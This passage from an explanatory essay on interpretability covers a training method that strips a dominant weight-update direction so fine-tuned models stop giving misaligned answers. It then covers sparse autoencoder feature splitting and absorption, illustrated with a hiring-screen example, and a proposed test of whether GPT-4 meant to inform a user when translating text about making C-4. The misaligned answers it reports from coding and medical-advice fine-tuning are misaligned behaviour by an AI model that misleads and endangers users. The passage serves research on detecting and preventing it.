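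Their method has three steps:

1. Train the model in the usual way and record how its weights change.
2. In each part of the network that changed, find the direction in which the weights moved most.
3. Discard that training, start again, and remove from every update the part that lies along this direction.

The model still uses the persona as it did before, for example to recognize malicious code, but doesn't learn to rely on it more. In a coding model, this approach removed all the misaligned answers while keeping 98% of the gain on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers to about a fifth.

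The method assumes that the unwanted factor dominates the weight changes. If the task itself dominates them, the direction may represent something the designers wanted the model to learn. Some misalignment remained in the medical case, which shows that the model could still produce bad answers in ways that holding the chosen direction fixed did not prevent. It doesn't show whether a model that gives such answers intends anyone to follow them.

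### One concept at different dictionary sizes

Each of these methods starts with a concept or direction that someone has chosen. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many features active at once.

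The features depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts, and the rest divide up old ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a yes-or-no attribute in the small language model GPT-2 that was spread over at least ten features, each responding to a different and apparently arbitrary set of prompts.

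In feature absorption, the general feature remains but no longer responds to some of the cases it should cover. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specializes in that name. Letting both respond would add an active feature without improving the reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that this turns a category and its members into mutually exclusive categories. No one would choose "female name except Lily" as a variable to hold fixed. The review reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and sparsity.

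Suppose a company wants to stop a program that screens job applications from favouring either sex, so it holds the feature for female names at zero. The program can no longer use that feature for Mary or Jane, but it can still treat Lily differently because her name has its own feature. If the feature for female names had split into several, the company would have to find them all and hold each one at zero.

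A smaller dictionary is not a reliable cure, since it may merge things the company wants to keep apart. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a single shared feature, such as "fruit", becomes cheaper than separate ones for apple, banana and pear. If *k* of the specific concepts are active, α measures how much each differs from the shared one, and λ is the penalty for each active feature, the change comes at

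```
λ = α² k / (k − 1)
```

When α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two fruits active and 0.375 with three. Above the threshold, the shared feature is favored. Granularity here depends on a penalty that engineers set to get a compact description, and the formula doesn't account for which differences matter morally.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 attempts to recover a known set of features from artificial data. None recovered the whole set, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. This is evidence about sparse autoencoders and doesn't settle how a real network divides things up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a dictionary can describe the model correctly even if its features differ from those that generated the data.

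Better features might still improve the test of intention. Researchers could leave the prompt unchanged and switch on an internal feature for "the user already knows this", instead of telling GPT-4 that the user already knew how to make C-4. If GPT-4 still translated the text, they would have some evidence that it had not been trying to inform the user. But they would first have to show that the feature covers this kind of knowledge, and that switching it on doesn't also change what GPT-4 takes the text to be about.
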